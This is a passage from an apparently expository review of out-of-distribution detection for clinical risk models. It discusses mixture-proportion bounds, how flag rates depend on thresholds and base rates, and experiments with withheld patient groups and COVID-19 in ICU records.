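The second bound assumes that the shifted cohort is a mixture. A fraction 1 − p of its patients are training-like, meaning that their records come from the same distribution as those at home, so the detector flags a share a of them. The remaining fraction p are new, and the detector flags an unknown share d of them. The overall flagged share is then

b = (1 − p)·a + p·d

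Since d cannot exceed 1, b is at most (1 − p)·a + p. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (b − a) / (1 − a) = 0.396 / 0.913 = 0.43

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proves this inequality for any rule that sorts records into normal and novel. Statisticians call the problem mixture proportion estimation. The paper also gives a version for finite samples, which adds a margin of error to both flagged shares. With 95% margins for cohorts of this size, the bound is still 0.43 to two digits.

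The bound equals the true p only if the detector flags every new patient. If it flags 80% of them, the equation gives p = 0.396 / (0.80 − 0.087), or 56%. If it flags 60%, p is 77%, and if it flags 48.3%, all the Chicago patients are new. The two flagged shares are equally consistent with all of these cases.

More data would not determine the proportion of new cases, p. Blanchard and colleagues show that one can always count some training-like patients as new and describe exactly the same mixture with a larger p. They therefore define p as the smallest proportion of new cases that explains the difference between the two populations. They also prove that, without assumptions about the new cases, no method gives a useful upper limit on p when the data are continuous. New cases can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ordinary ones, so, they write, "we can never be sure that there are no novelties".

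The calculation does not show that the 52% of Chicago admissions the forest did not flag resemble Boston patients, and the lengths of their records suggest that many do not. If p were exactly 0.43, every unflagged Chicago patient would be training-like, and their first-day records would average about 62 tokens, like those of unflagged patients in Boston. They averaged 352, so p must be larger than 0.43. The additional new patients may be ordinary patients with fuller charts, because "new" here means only that the record does not come from the Boston distribution.

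A hospital that already has a batch of records from the shifted cohort can build a better detector. Blanchard and colleagues note that searching for places where home records are sparse, as an isolation forest does, is the best strategy only if new cases are spread evenly over the space that ordinary records occupy. New cases that sit where ordinary records are dense escape it. Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell home records from the unlabeled records of the new cohort. Write h₀ for the density of home records, h₁ for that of the new kind, and h for the mixture that the hospital observes. Then

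h(x) / h₀(x) = (1 − p) + p · h₁(x) / h₀(x)

The classifier learns the ratio on the left, which rises whenever the ratio on the right does, so both rank patients in the same order. With enough data, the hospital gets the best possible detector for any false positive rate it chooses, without any labeled examples of new patients. But the method needs a batch of records, so it can't help with the first patient of an unfamiliar kind. In Chicago, the classifier would probably first learn that the records are longer.

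### How the share moves with the threshold

Burkhart and colleagues report flagged shares at one threshold. An invented example shows how much the shares depend on that threshold. It assumes that anomaly scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each cohort, and that the shifted cohort's mean is 1.32 higher. This gives the observed 8.7% and 48.3% at one threshold and the following shares at others.

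| Flagged at home (a) | Flagged in shifted cohort (b) | b − a | (b − a)/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 8.7% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 74% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The two cohorts are the same in every row, yet the flagged share in the shifted cohort ranges from 16% to 91%. A report that "48% of patients were outliers" means little unless it also gives the flagged share in the unshifted cohort.

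As the threshold falls, the gap b − a peaks at 0.49, the full distance between the two curves, while the bound on p keeps rising. It keeps rising because p is 1 in this example, meaning that no part of the second curve is a scaled-down copy of the first. Blanchard and colleagues find that, under a common regularity condition, the bound is tightest when the rule flags almost everyone at home. The estimate then rests on the few patients left unflagged and becomes unreliable, so an analyst has to compromise between a tight bound and a reliable estimate.

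### Who receives the flags

In practice, unfamiliar patients usually arrive among familiar ones, not as a separate group like the shifted cohort so far. Suppose 5% of the patients arriving in Boston came from a population like Chicago's. Of 1,000 arrivals, 50 would belong to the shifted cohort, and the detector would flag 24 of them. It would also flag 82 of the other 950. Only 24 of the 106 flags, or 23%, would be for shifted patients.

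In general, if a fraction q of arrivals comes from the shifted cohort, the share of flags that fall on it is

q·b / (q·b + (1 − q)·a)

This gives 58% for q = 0.2 and 85% for q = 0.5. A flag is still informative when q is 0.05, because it raises the chance that a patient belongs to the shifted cohort from 5% to 23%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to 3%. A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more shifted patients. In the first row of the table, 45% of the flags would fall on shifted patients, but the detector would catch only 8 of the 50.

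The other flags go mainly to very sick patients. Of the flagged test admissions in Boston, 87% had been in intensive care within the first day, compared with 8% of the unflagged ones. These patients are unusual among Boston admissions, but they come from the same hospital and years as the training data. As long as most patients are local, a flag from this detector mostly indicates severe illness.

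### From "flagged" to "untrustworthy"

The case for distrusting flagged predictions depends on two assumptions, that a flagged record comes from outside the training distribution and that the model predicts badly there. The base-rate example shows that the first can be false for most flagged patients. The second has exceptions, as does the idea that predictions for unflagged patients are safe.

Guérin and colleagues separate the two issues by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

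D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, whether or not it is OOD. The scope is specific to a model and changes if a developer retrains it, whereas an input's OOD status depends only on the task and the training data.

In the Chicago study, the forest used only the representation, so each patient got one flag for all four predicted outcomes. Yet the AUROC was 0.88 for death in hospital and 0.53, close to guessing, for later admission to intensive care. The flag therefore could not show which predictions had transferred well. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death transfers better because it is a distinct and well-documented event.

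OOD status and model scope can disagree because the model may be right about an OOD patient. For example, a patient in Chicago with very low blood pressure and failing kidneys may have a far longer chart than anyone similar in Boston, and the model may still correctly predict a high risk of death. Rejecting that prediction discards useful information, which Guérin and colleagues describe as a loss of availability.

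The model may also be wrong about a familiar patient, and "wrong" has two meanings for a predicted risk. Let r be the true risk, the fraction of patients with the same record who would die, and f the predicted risk. The expected squared error is

r(1 − r) + (f − r)²

The first term is chance, which remains even if the predicted risk is exactly right. The second term is the model's error, which is large when, for example, the model predicts a 4% risk for a well-represented group whose true risk is 12%. There is no particular reason for an anomaly score to be high in either case.

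Guérin and colleagues also measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They combined 27 collections of OOD images with two networks and simulated the detector using the known origin of each image. When the OOD images showed classes missing from the training data, every flag was justified, because the network could only misclassify them. The detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. With altered images of known classes, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. The ranking of six real detectors depended on whether the task was to catch OOD images or errors.

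Every patient either survives or dies, so the correct answer is always one that a mortality model can give. Chicago patients are therefore more like the altered images, where flags were a worse guide to errors, than like images from a class missing from the model.

The argument fails under pure concept shift, which no detector can find from the records. If two hospitals see the same distribution of records but the same record implies different risks, a equals b at every threshold and both bounds are zero. Suppose one hospital moves 20% of patients with a certain record to intensive care, and another, with fewer beds, moves 5%. A model trained at the first would overestimate these patients' risk fourfold at the second, but the detector would flag the same share of records at both. Burkhart and colleagues name hospital policies, bed availability and pandemic triage as likely influences on intensive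 care admission that the data may not show.

### Why the best rules differ

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best possible rules for detecting OOD inputs and for finding errors are different, so even a very good OOD detector is not necessarily good at finding errors.

For errors, suppose that passing a case to a human costs c, between 0 and 1, and accepting a wrong prediction costs 1. If the classifier picks the most probable class, it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). Accepting the prediction costs that much on average, so the best rule is to reject when

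1 − max P(y | x) > c

This is known as Chow's rule. For OOD detection, the costly mistakes are rejecting a training-like input and accepting an OOD one. If a fraction q of inputs are OOD and both mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to reject when

p(x | training-like) / p(x | OOD) ≤ q / (1 − q)

The first rule depends only on the outcome, and the second only on how common the input is in each population. For a mortality model with c = 0.1, Chow's rule refers patients whose risk is between 10% and 90%. It accepts a predicted risk of 2% however unusual the record, provided that 2% is the true risk. The OOD rule with q = 0.05 rejects only records at least 19 times as common among OOD patients as among training-like ones. A flag in the Boston and Chicago example multiplies the odds by 5.6, which is not enough to reject anyone under this rule.

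Zhu and colleagues used scores designed for OOD detection to separate correct from incorrect predictions on familiar classes. On small photographs in ten classes, one network's plain confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90, while two popular OOD scores, energy and ODIN, reached 0.85 and 0.79. With a hundred classes, confidence reached 0.85, energy 0.77 and ODIN 0.69. The pattern held for most of the methods and networks they tried. These scores come from a classifier's outputs, so the size of the drop in AUROC is weak evidence about isolation forests, but the two rules apply to any detector.

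### Distance, uncertainty and origin

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores are poor even at OOD detection, because they don't measure where an input came from.

A distance score measures how far an input's representation lies from those seen in training. An OOD input can lie close to them, as the dogs did to the cats in the three-class experiment. Even when the representation captures the difference, variation in irrelevant directions can hide it. For four models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that best distinguished a given OOD dataset from the training data. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions requires examples from the OOD dataset, and directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others. A hospital has the same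 problem because nobody knows in advance which of the 768 numbers in a representation will matter for the next unfamiliar patient.

Uncertainty scores have the opposite weakness, because they measure how uncertain the model is between the outcomes it knows, and it may be uncertain about familiar inputs. A patient with even odds of survival, for example, may be typical of intensive care. Photographs that showed several objects at once made the models uncertain, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models were also often confident about OOD images, so thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted more than 60% of OOD ones on average.

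Estimating the density of the training data does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues point out that a low p(x) is not the same as a high p(OOD | x), which also depends on how common the input is among OOD data. In their one-dimensional example, training data come from a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD data from one centered on 2. The perfect density model of the training data gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centered far to the left ranks larger values as more anomalous and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

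How much of this applies to patient records is debatable. In *Position*, the conference version of the paper, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) aim their criticism at classifiers trained on labeled examples, whereas an EHR foundation model learns to predict the whole record. The longer version also covers broader training, and the largest model they tested, which learned from internet-scale images without labels, still showed more than 5% error that no score based on its features could remove. The points about irrelevant directions and density apply directly to a detector fitted only to Boston representations.

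They also suggest that, for images from a different hospital, a model that stays accurate on them may be more useful than a detector that flags them. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a classifier to be uncertain about outside examples, its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

### What defenders can reply

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The correction gives the defenders only limited support, because the paper also finds a gap between detectors that have seen OOD examples and those that have not, and presents its results as complementary to those of Li and colleagues.

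Another reply is to accept the point about density but use a different score. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio of two densities is a principled basis for detection, not just a patch for a failing method. A hospital with a batch of unlabeled records from the new population can estimate such a ratio, as in the method of Blanchard and colleagues. The objection then applies only to detectors fitted to training data alone, including the Boston forest.

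The strongest reply concerns errors. Chow's rule needs the true probability of each outcome, and a model's estimate of it may be worthless for an unfamiliar patient. A detector can tell staff when to doubt the estimate, and it can do so on the first day, before anyone knows the outcome. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) makes the argument exact by looking for the best rule when both kinds of mistake are costly. Let e(x) be the expected cost of the best prediction for a training-like patient. Let k₁ be the cost of referring such a patient to a doctor, k₂ the cost of accepting a prediction for an OOD patient, and k₃ the cost of referring an OOD patient. Comparing the average cost of accepting with that of referring shows that it is best to refer when

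e(x) + (k₂ − k₃) · q/(1 − q) · p(x | OOD)/p(x | training-like) ≥ k₁

The optimal rule adds the expected error to the density ratio, so an OOD score supplies one of its two terms. This is compatible with the proof by Zhu and colleagues, which treats the two tasks separately.

The rule's outcome depends heavily on k₂. Suppose q = 0.05, k₁ = 0.10, k₃ = 0 and a patient's expected error is 0.04. If the flag is all the hospital knows about the density ratio, the ratio is b/a = 5.6 for a flagged patient and (1 − b)/(1 − a) = 0.57 for an unflagged one. With k₂ = 0.5, the left side is 0.19 for the flagged patient and 0.05 for the unflagged one, so only the flagged patient goes to the doctor. With k₂ = 0.1, the left side for the flagged patient drops to 0.07, and the hospital should accept her prediction too.

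The theorem also assumes that k₂ is the same for every OOD patient, whatever the model predicts. That makes sense for an image of an unknown class, where every answer is wrong. For patients from another hospital, k₂ depends on how good the predictions are there. The AUROCs in Chicago suggest a low value for death and a high one for admission to intensive care. Neither a nor b contains this information, so a hospital can estimate k₂ only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

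## Experiments with withheld patient groups and a new disease

Nobody knows which of the flagged Chicago patients belonged to a kind of patient missing from the Boston model's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving a known group, such as people with epilepsy, out of the training data and including it at test time. Because they know who belongs to the group, they can measure how well an anomaly score separates it from everyone else.

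### How the experiment works

Researchers split one dataset into home and withheld patients, and train the prediction model and the detector on part of the home patients. The detector then scores the remaining home patients and the withheld ones. Researchers usually report the AUROC, with the withheld patients as positives.

If all the patients come from the same wards and laboratories, a gap in scores has to come from the patients themselves or from how staff treat them. A transfer study can't isolate these causes because the records themselves differ between hospitals. First-day records in Chicago were four times as long as in Boston, and a forest may flag patients for that alone. To withhold a group, though, the researcher has to think of it in advance, and the next unfamiliar patient at a real hospital may belong to a group nobody thought of, or to none. Withholding a group also leaves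 the laboratory, software and local policies unchanged, while all of these change at once when a model moves to another hospital. A detector's AUROC on withheld groups is therefore a poor guide to the share of records it will flag there. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) describes a design closer to real use, with one autoencoder trained on each hospital's dataset, so that each hospital can serve as both the home and the unfamiliar population.

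The withheld group has to be missing from every training step. In the faulty document benchmark from *Decodable but Not Detectable*, memos were meant to be withheld but had leaked into training, and the detector rated them as more ordinary than new documents from the in-distribution classes. It is easy to make the same mistake with an EHR foundation model. If a developer removes epilepsy patients from the isolation forest's training data but not from the foundation model's, the test uses a representation that has already learned about epilepsy. The developer also has to delete the column that defines the group, since otherwise a detector trained only on women can identify men from the sex column alone.

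### Eleven withheld groups in Boston

Ulmer and colleagues ran this experiment on two intensive care datasets. MIMIC-III is an earlier release of the Boston database, and eICU contains stays from many US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They computed six statistics for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pH and level of consciousness, over seven stretches of the first 48 hours, giving 588 numbers per patient. These numbers don't include age, sex, ethnicity or diagnosis, so a detector had to recognize a group from its physiology and care.

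With help from medical professionals, the researchers chose eleven groups in the Boston data: newborns, women, men, Black patients, white patients, elective admissions, emergency admissions, and patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, complicated high blood pressure or thyroid disorders. Most of their scores measured the mortality model's uncertainty, either by how close its predicted risk was to 50% or by how much several versions of the model disagreed. Two others came from separate models of the training data. One was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the other was based on probabilistic principal component analysis, which summarizes the data by a few directions of greatest variation.

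The scores reliably picked out only the newborns. In the Boston data, newborns also differed most from the other patients, with significant differences in 70% of the 588 features. But the scores failed to pick out elective admissions, which differed in 64% of the features in Boston and 81% in eICU.

A statistically significant difference can be tiny when the groups are large. Suppose the mean heart rate of 4,500 elective patients is a tenth of a standard deviation below that of 22,000 others. The gap is about six standard errors wide, so any significance test will detect it, yet heart rate alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of only 0.53. Many such gaps can together separate the groups better, but only if the method has information about the direction of each one. A detector fitted to home patients has no information about where the withheld patients will lie. In Ulmer and colleagues'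 plot of eICU patients, the elective admissions were scattered among the others.

The most worrying result was that the uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at detecting emergency admissions, for which the models also predicted poorly. Excluding one model that trained badly throughout, the AUROC for predicting death was 0.71 to 0.75 among withheld emergency admissions and 0.86 to 0.88 among withheld elective ones. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that such models would confidently give poor predictions, and that staff would notice the problem only after several patients.

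Part of the loss may come from the small training set, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the Boston stays and withholding them left 13% of the data for training. In eICU, where they were 3% of the stays, a neural network still reached 0.82 on them. Training size probably doesn't explain all of the loss, though, because a network trained without White patients, who made up 71% of the Boston stays, still reached 0.83 on them.

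Ulmer and colleagues also treated each whole dataset as the unfamiliar population for models trained on the other. On a two-dimensional map of the 588 numbers, the two datasets hardly overlapped. The mapping method, t-SNE, can exaggerate gaps, but the autoencoder and the principal component model also did best at telling the datasets apart. Even so, neural networks trained on one dataset predicted death in the other with an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions, compared with about 0.85 on their own dataset. Predictions were therefore good for patients who looked very different from the training data, although they had been poor for the emergency admissions, which went undetected.

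### When a missed group is not a failure

Men and women went undetected in these tests, as did every other withheld group except the newborns. Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) argue in *BEDS-Bench* that this isn't necessarily a fault. They trained seven kinds of model on the first 24 hours of intensive care records, again from MIMIC-III. A random forest trained on men predicted death with an AUROC of 0.81 in men and 0.82 in women, and one trained on women did about equally well in both. The predicted risks were also about as close to the observed death rates in one sex as in the other. The model's uncertainty separated men from women with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.51. Since the predictions were about as good for the other sex, greater uncertainty there wouldn't have been justified.

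The result was different for age. Avati and colleagues trained models on patients aged 15 to 50 and tested them on older ones. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death and the AUROC for detecting the older group from the model's uncertainty. The Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty is meant to grow with distance from the training data.

| Test patients | Random forest: death | Random forest: detection | Gaussian process: death | Gaussian process: detection |
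|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 50 (home) | 0.78 | – | 0.78 | – |
| 50 to 60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 60 to 70 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 70 to 80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Over 80 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The random forest detected every older group about equally well, so its detection AUROC did not reflect how much worse its predictions were for patients over 80. It ranked patients aged 50 to 60 by risk as accurately as younger patients, but flagging them was still partly justified because its risk estimates were less accurate for them. The average gap between predicted risk and observed death rate was 0.19 in that group and 0.12 in younger patients. The Gaussian process had lower detection scores overall, but they rose as its predictions got worse, which is more useful to a doctor.

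Results for the most extreme groups depended heavily on the model. Avati and colleagues also used data from a children's intensive care unit in Zhejiang, China, and the Boston newborns. When they trained on newborns and tested on adults, one model's uncertainty detected the adults with an AUROC of 1.000 and another's with an AUROC of 0.000, so the second model was more certain about every adult than about any newborn. Seven models trained on adults predicted newborn deaths with AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.95. Since as few as 0.5% of the newborns died, each of these AUROCs was probably calculated from only a few deaths.

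Avati and colleagues also doubt whether uncertainty is well defined when deaths are rare. By the usual measure, uncertainty is highest when the predicted risk is 50%. But if only one patient in ten dies, a predicted risk of 50% is a strong warning, and it is odd to treat it as a lack of information. A detector that uses this measure can label a very sick patient as unfamiliar just because her predicted risk is high.

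### Near and far groups across 24 detectors

Two years later, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 24 detectors on newer versions of the same kind of data, with 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. Seven model the training data directly, and 17 use the output or internal representation of a network trained to predict mortality. The table compares five of the detectors. The last two columns use the same ResNet. One measures the Mahalanobis distance in the network's representation, treating survivors and patients who died as separate groups, and the other uses the confidence of the network's prediction.

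| Home patients and unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Local outlier factor | Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance in network | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU; all of MIMIC-IV | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| MIMIC-IV; all of eICU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| MIMIC-IV cardiovascular unit; other units | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| eICU white patients; other ethnicities | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
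| MIMIC-IV over 70; younger | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| eICU over 70; younger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is almost solved and near-OOD detection is not. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar patients, the autoencoder wrongly flags 0.2% of MIMIC-IV patients when the unfamiliar patients come from eICU. When eICU is instead split by age, it wrongly flags 94% of the familiar patients, about the same as flagging people at random. Splits by sex gave AUROCs close to 0.5 with every detector in both datasets.

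The low scores for age may reflect the split more than the detectors. The split separates a patient of 69 from a patient of 71, and no method could tell them apart from their heart rate and blood pressure. Azizmalayeri and colleagues accept that the groups may largely overlap. To avoid this overlap, they also multiplied one randomly chosen value in each record by 10, 100 or 1,000. In eICU, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.81 for a factor of ten and 0.90 for a factor of a thousand. A tenfold error is large for most measurements, so the detector could improve even where a difference certainly exists. The AUROC may have stayed below 1 because some values are zero or close to it, and multiplying them changes little.

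The same test shows why a network's confidence is a poor anomaly score. Suppose a model computes the risk of death from one standardized measurement x as 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 0.5x)). At x = 2 the risk is 27%. If a typing error turns the 2 into a 20, the risk becomes 99.97%, so the model appears far more certain about the faulty record. In eICU, the AUROC of the ResNet's confidence fell from 0.49 for errors of a factor of ten to 0.17 for errors of a factor of a thousand. The FT-Transformer, a transformer network, mostly avoided this problem, with an AUROC of 0.71 for a factor of a thousand. But in a small artificial example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found directions in which the transformer's confidence also rose far from the data.

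Scoring records by their distance in the representation instead of by the model's confidence raised the same ResNet's AUROC from 0.20 to 1.00 for a whole unfamiliar dataset, and from 0.17 to 0.91 for the thousandfold error. This supports detectors that work on patient representations, as in Boston. Distance helped little with the near groups, where the AUROC was at best 0.58 for ethnicity and 0.55 for age.

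However, the near-perfect scores for whole datasets come from the same two databases between which Ulmer and colleagues moved their mortality models without loss of performance. The comparison is rough because the database versions and patient selection differ, but it suggests that an excellent far-OOD detector could flag nearly every patient in a cohort on which the model works well. A detector could separate the datasets using only the number of measurements in each time window, which is an input in both studies and depends on how often a hospital records vital signs.

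### Newer detectors and other kinds of data

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, tried a new detector on three of these eICU tests: ethnicity, age and multiplied values. They used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, in which each connection applies its own adjustable curve to one input. Training changes a curve only near the values that occur in the data, so the detector compares the trained network with an untrained copy. If a patient's values fall where the curves are the same in both, she is probably unlike the patients in the training data.

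Each curve takes only one input, so the method, like the standard isolation forest, can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Canevaro and colleagues reduce this weakness by dividing the training patients into clusters and fitting one network to each. Their detector had the highest average AUROC on all three medical tests and four image tests. An average over near and far groups can be high even when results on the near groups are weak, so this isn't strong evidence that anyone can now detect a withheld age group.

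The detectors have also proved unreliable outside tabular records. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for models that predict cancer patients' survival from scans. They defined the unfamiliar group by scanner settings, which let them study a change in equipment separately from a change in patients. They found that common detectors designed for classification can fail on survival models, which estimate how risk develops over time and don't choose between classes. A score based on class confidence therefore has no obvious counterpart in these models.

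### Patients who are sicker than the training group

Zadorozhny and colleagues formed their unfamiliar groups differently, using the kind of patients that many studies already exclude before training. The task was to predict which intensive care patients in Amsterdam would die or need readmission within seven days of discharge, so the training data cover people who are nearly ready to leave. Patients on a ventilator, a kidney replacement machine or strong heart drugs are outside that population, but may enter it a few days later. Zadorozhny and colleagues tested six detectors on 56 values per patient per day. They chose only detectors that model the training data, because uncertainty scores had done so badly in the study by Ulmer and colleagues.

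When the training data covered only the last day of each stay, the detectors' AUROC generally rose with the number of days a patient had left in intensive care. The normalizing flow was almost perfect for patients four to five days from discharge, and its AUROC reached 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart and blood pressure. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that no input directly records whether a patient is on a ventilator, so the detectors had to infer it. However, the inputs include the volume of each breath and the oxygen content of the inhaled air, which nearly reveal it.

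These results are far better than those for age and ethnicity, probably because the groups differ far more. A patient who needs drugs to maintain her blood pressure differs from one about to go home in many measurements. Similarly, most of the test patients that the Boston forest flagged had been in intensive care. A detector works well when severity of illness defines the group, but a doctor at the bedside already knows that the patient is on a ventilator. The flag is therefore useful mainly as an automatic check against applying the discharge model to such patients.

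Zadorozhny and colleagues also tested the models on a new disease, using data from 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19 from the same intensive care unit. The flow reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both groups. The autoencoder, the principal component model and a variational autoencoder, which also models how the compressed values are distributed, exceeded 0.70 for the confirmed cases.

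The flow may have separated the COVID-19 patients from the comparison patients for reasons other than the disease itself. The comparison patients met the criteria for the discharge model, which exclude days on a ventilator, and many patients with severe COVID-19 need one. The COVID-19 records also came from a separate national data collection made during the pandemic. The flow separated suspected cases about as well as confirmed ones, which fits these explanations, although some of the suspected patients may have had the disease.

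### The probability of a record under a generative model

An EHR foundation model that predicts each event from the ones before it offers another way to detect the unfamiliar. Multiplying its predictions gives the probability of a whole record, and a low probability suggests that the record is unusual. The product shrinks with every event, so long records would always look improbable. The usual remedy is to average the logarithm over the n events:

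score = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This score would be 0 if the model predicted every event with certainty. Language researchers use its exponential, called perplexity, to measure how well a model fits a text.

The average doesn't depend directly on the length of the record, but it does depend on its contents. In the coding that Burkhart and colleagues used, a test result is one of ten tokens that are about equally common in Boston. If nothing earlier in the record helps to predict the result, it has a probability of 1/10 and adds 2.3 to the sum. A token that nearly always follows the one before it adds almost nothing. A hospital that orders more tests with unpredictable results can therefore have higher scores even if its patients are no more unusual.

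*A GPT-based EHR Modeling System for Unsupervised Novel Disease Detection* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower version of this score. The researchers had records of 120,714 inpatients at Boston Medical Center, a different hospital from the one that supplied MIMIC-IV. They divided each stay into four-hour periods, described each period by 31 variables such as vital signs, and trained a transformer to predict the next period from the earlier ones. The training data ended on December 31, 2018, before anyone had COVID-19.

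Their score uses only the model's predictions for one outcome at a time: intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. For a stay of n periods it is

score = −(1/(n − 1)) Σ log pᵢ, summed over i = 2, …, n,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model had given to what then happened. If it put the chance of intensive care in the next period at 60% and the patient stayed on an ordinary ward, that period contributes −log 0.4, or 0.92. If it had put the chance at 5%, the period contributes 0.05.

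Hao and colleagues also computed the score separately for periods in which the outcome did not occur. This version is high for patients who did better than the model predicted. For example, a 76-year-old woman with COVID-19 needed a ventilator immediately after admission but went home six days later. Her score for death was 0.31, the same as if the model had predicted a 27% chance of death in every four-hour period.

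This version, applied to intensive care, detected individual COVID-19 patients best, with an AUROC of 0.783 on admissions from January 2019 to mid-May 2020. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, reached 0.739. The same score with linear models in place of the transformer reached 0.717. Hao and colleagues explain that COVID-19 caused alarming vital signs but killed a fairly small proportion of patients, so many did better than their measurements suggested.

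The 0.783 is the best result from 18 combinations of outcome, score and input variables, and the others range down to 0.37. Without vital signs, the best score was the opposite one, which is high for patients who did worse than expected, and it reached only 0.657. Before an outbreak, a hospital wouldn't know which of the two scores to use, because it wouldn't know whether patients with the new disease would do better or worse than the model predicted. As computed here, the score also covers the whole stay, so a doctor would not have it on the first day, when an isolation forest could already flag the patient.

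### How many other patients such a score flags

Hao and colleagues do not report how many patients without COVID-19 their score would flag. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.783 implies that a threshold flagging 5% of patients without COVID-19 would flag roughly 30% of those with it.

From January 2020 to January 2023, 6.2% of admissions had COVID-19. Out of 1,000 admissions, the hospital would flag 18 of the 62 COVID-19 patients and 47 of the 938 others. If only 1% of admissions had the disease, as might happen at the start of an outbreak, it would flag 3 of the 10 COVID-19 patients and about 50 others. A doctor reviewing these flags one by one could not expect to discover a new disease.

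Hao and colleagues got better results by averaging the scores of all patients admitted in the same few days. Averaging over three-day intervals raised the AUROC to 0.922, where an interval counted as positive if it contained at least one COVID-19 admission. Averaging removes much of the random variation between patients, and in spring 2020 many patients had the disease at once.

The 21 positive intervals, however, all fell at the end of the test period. They cover 63 days, almost exactly the time from the hospital's first COVID-19 admission on March 13, 2020 to the end of the test data. The AUROC of 0.922 therefore measures how well the score separates the last nine weeks from the 14 months before. Anything else that changed in March 2020 could also have raised it, including the absence of patients who postponed other treatment.

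Hao and colleagues also report a weighted F1 score of 0.93, which reflects both missed anomalous intervals and false alarms. Since 145 of the 166 intervals were normal, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.81. They found one clear false alarm, around January 2019, and suggest that an unusually long flu season with two waves caused it. The score for death first signaled an anomaly within about a week of the first confirmed admission, so it would not have detected the disease earlier than an existing laboratory test. It might give the first warning of a disease that has no test yet.

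*A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (2024) applies the same idea to emergency departments but uses explicit models of the known diseases instead of a transformer. Each day, the system computes the probability of all patients' findings, assuming that each patient has one of those diseases. If this probability is lower than in earlier weeks, an unmodeled disease may have arrived. The signal is for the whole department and doesn't identify individual patients.

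There is still little work on free-text records. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of language-processing methods for infectious diseases, found only three eligible studies on emerging or unknown diseases. One searched more than 28 million emergency visits in New York City for groups of complaints that didn't fit any topic learned from earlier visits.

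## Whether predictions are worse for flagged patients

The experiments with withheld groups tested whether detectors recognize unfamiliar patients, but a doctor who sees a flag wants to know whether the predicted risk beside it is less accurate than usual. Researchers can find out by waiting for the outcomes and comparing the model's errors on flagged and unflagged patients. The results so far conflict. A study of Dutch heart patients found larger errors in the flagged group at all five hospitals it covered, while the Chicago study found that the model ranked patients almost equally well in both groups.

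### Heart-valve patients in five Dutch hospitals

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) predicted death within 30 days of an aortic valve replacement through a catheter. Doctors offer this procedure to people with a severely narrowed aortic valve for whom open surgery is impossible or high-risk. The data came from the Netherlands Heart Registration, which collects these cases from Dutch hospitals under a common data dictionary. The study included 10,693 patients from the five hospitals with the most cases, and 3.3% of them died.

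Each hospital in turn served as the new hospital. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients at the other four, the development hospitals, and used the remaining 20% as an internal test. The model's 15 inputs were ordinary chart variables such as age, kidney function, the heart's pumping strength and the catheter route. An autoencoder trained only on development data then scored each patient at the new hospital by reconstruction error. The researchers flagged patients whose error exceeded that of 90% of the development patients, so by design the rule flags about 10% of patients at the development hospitals.

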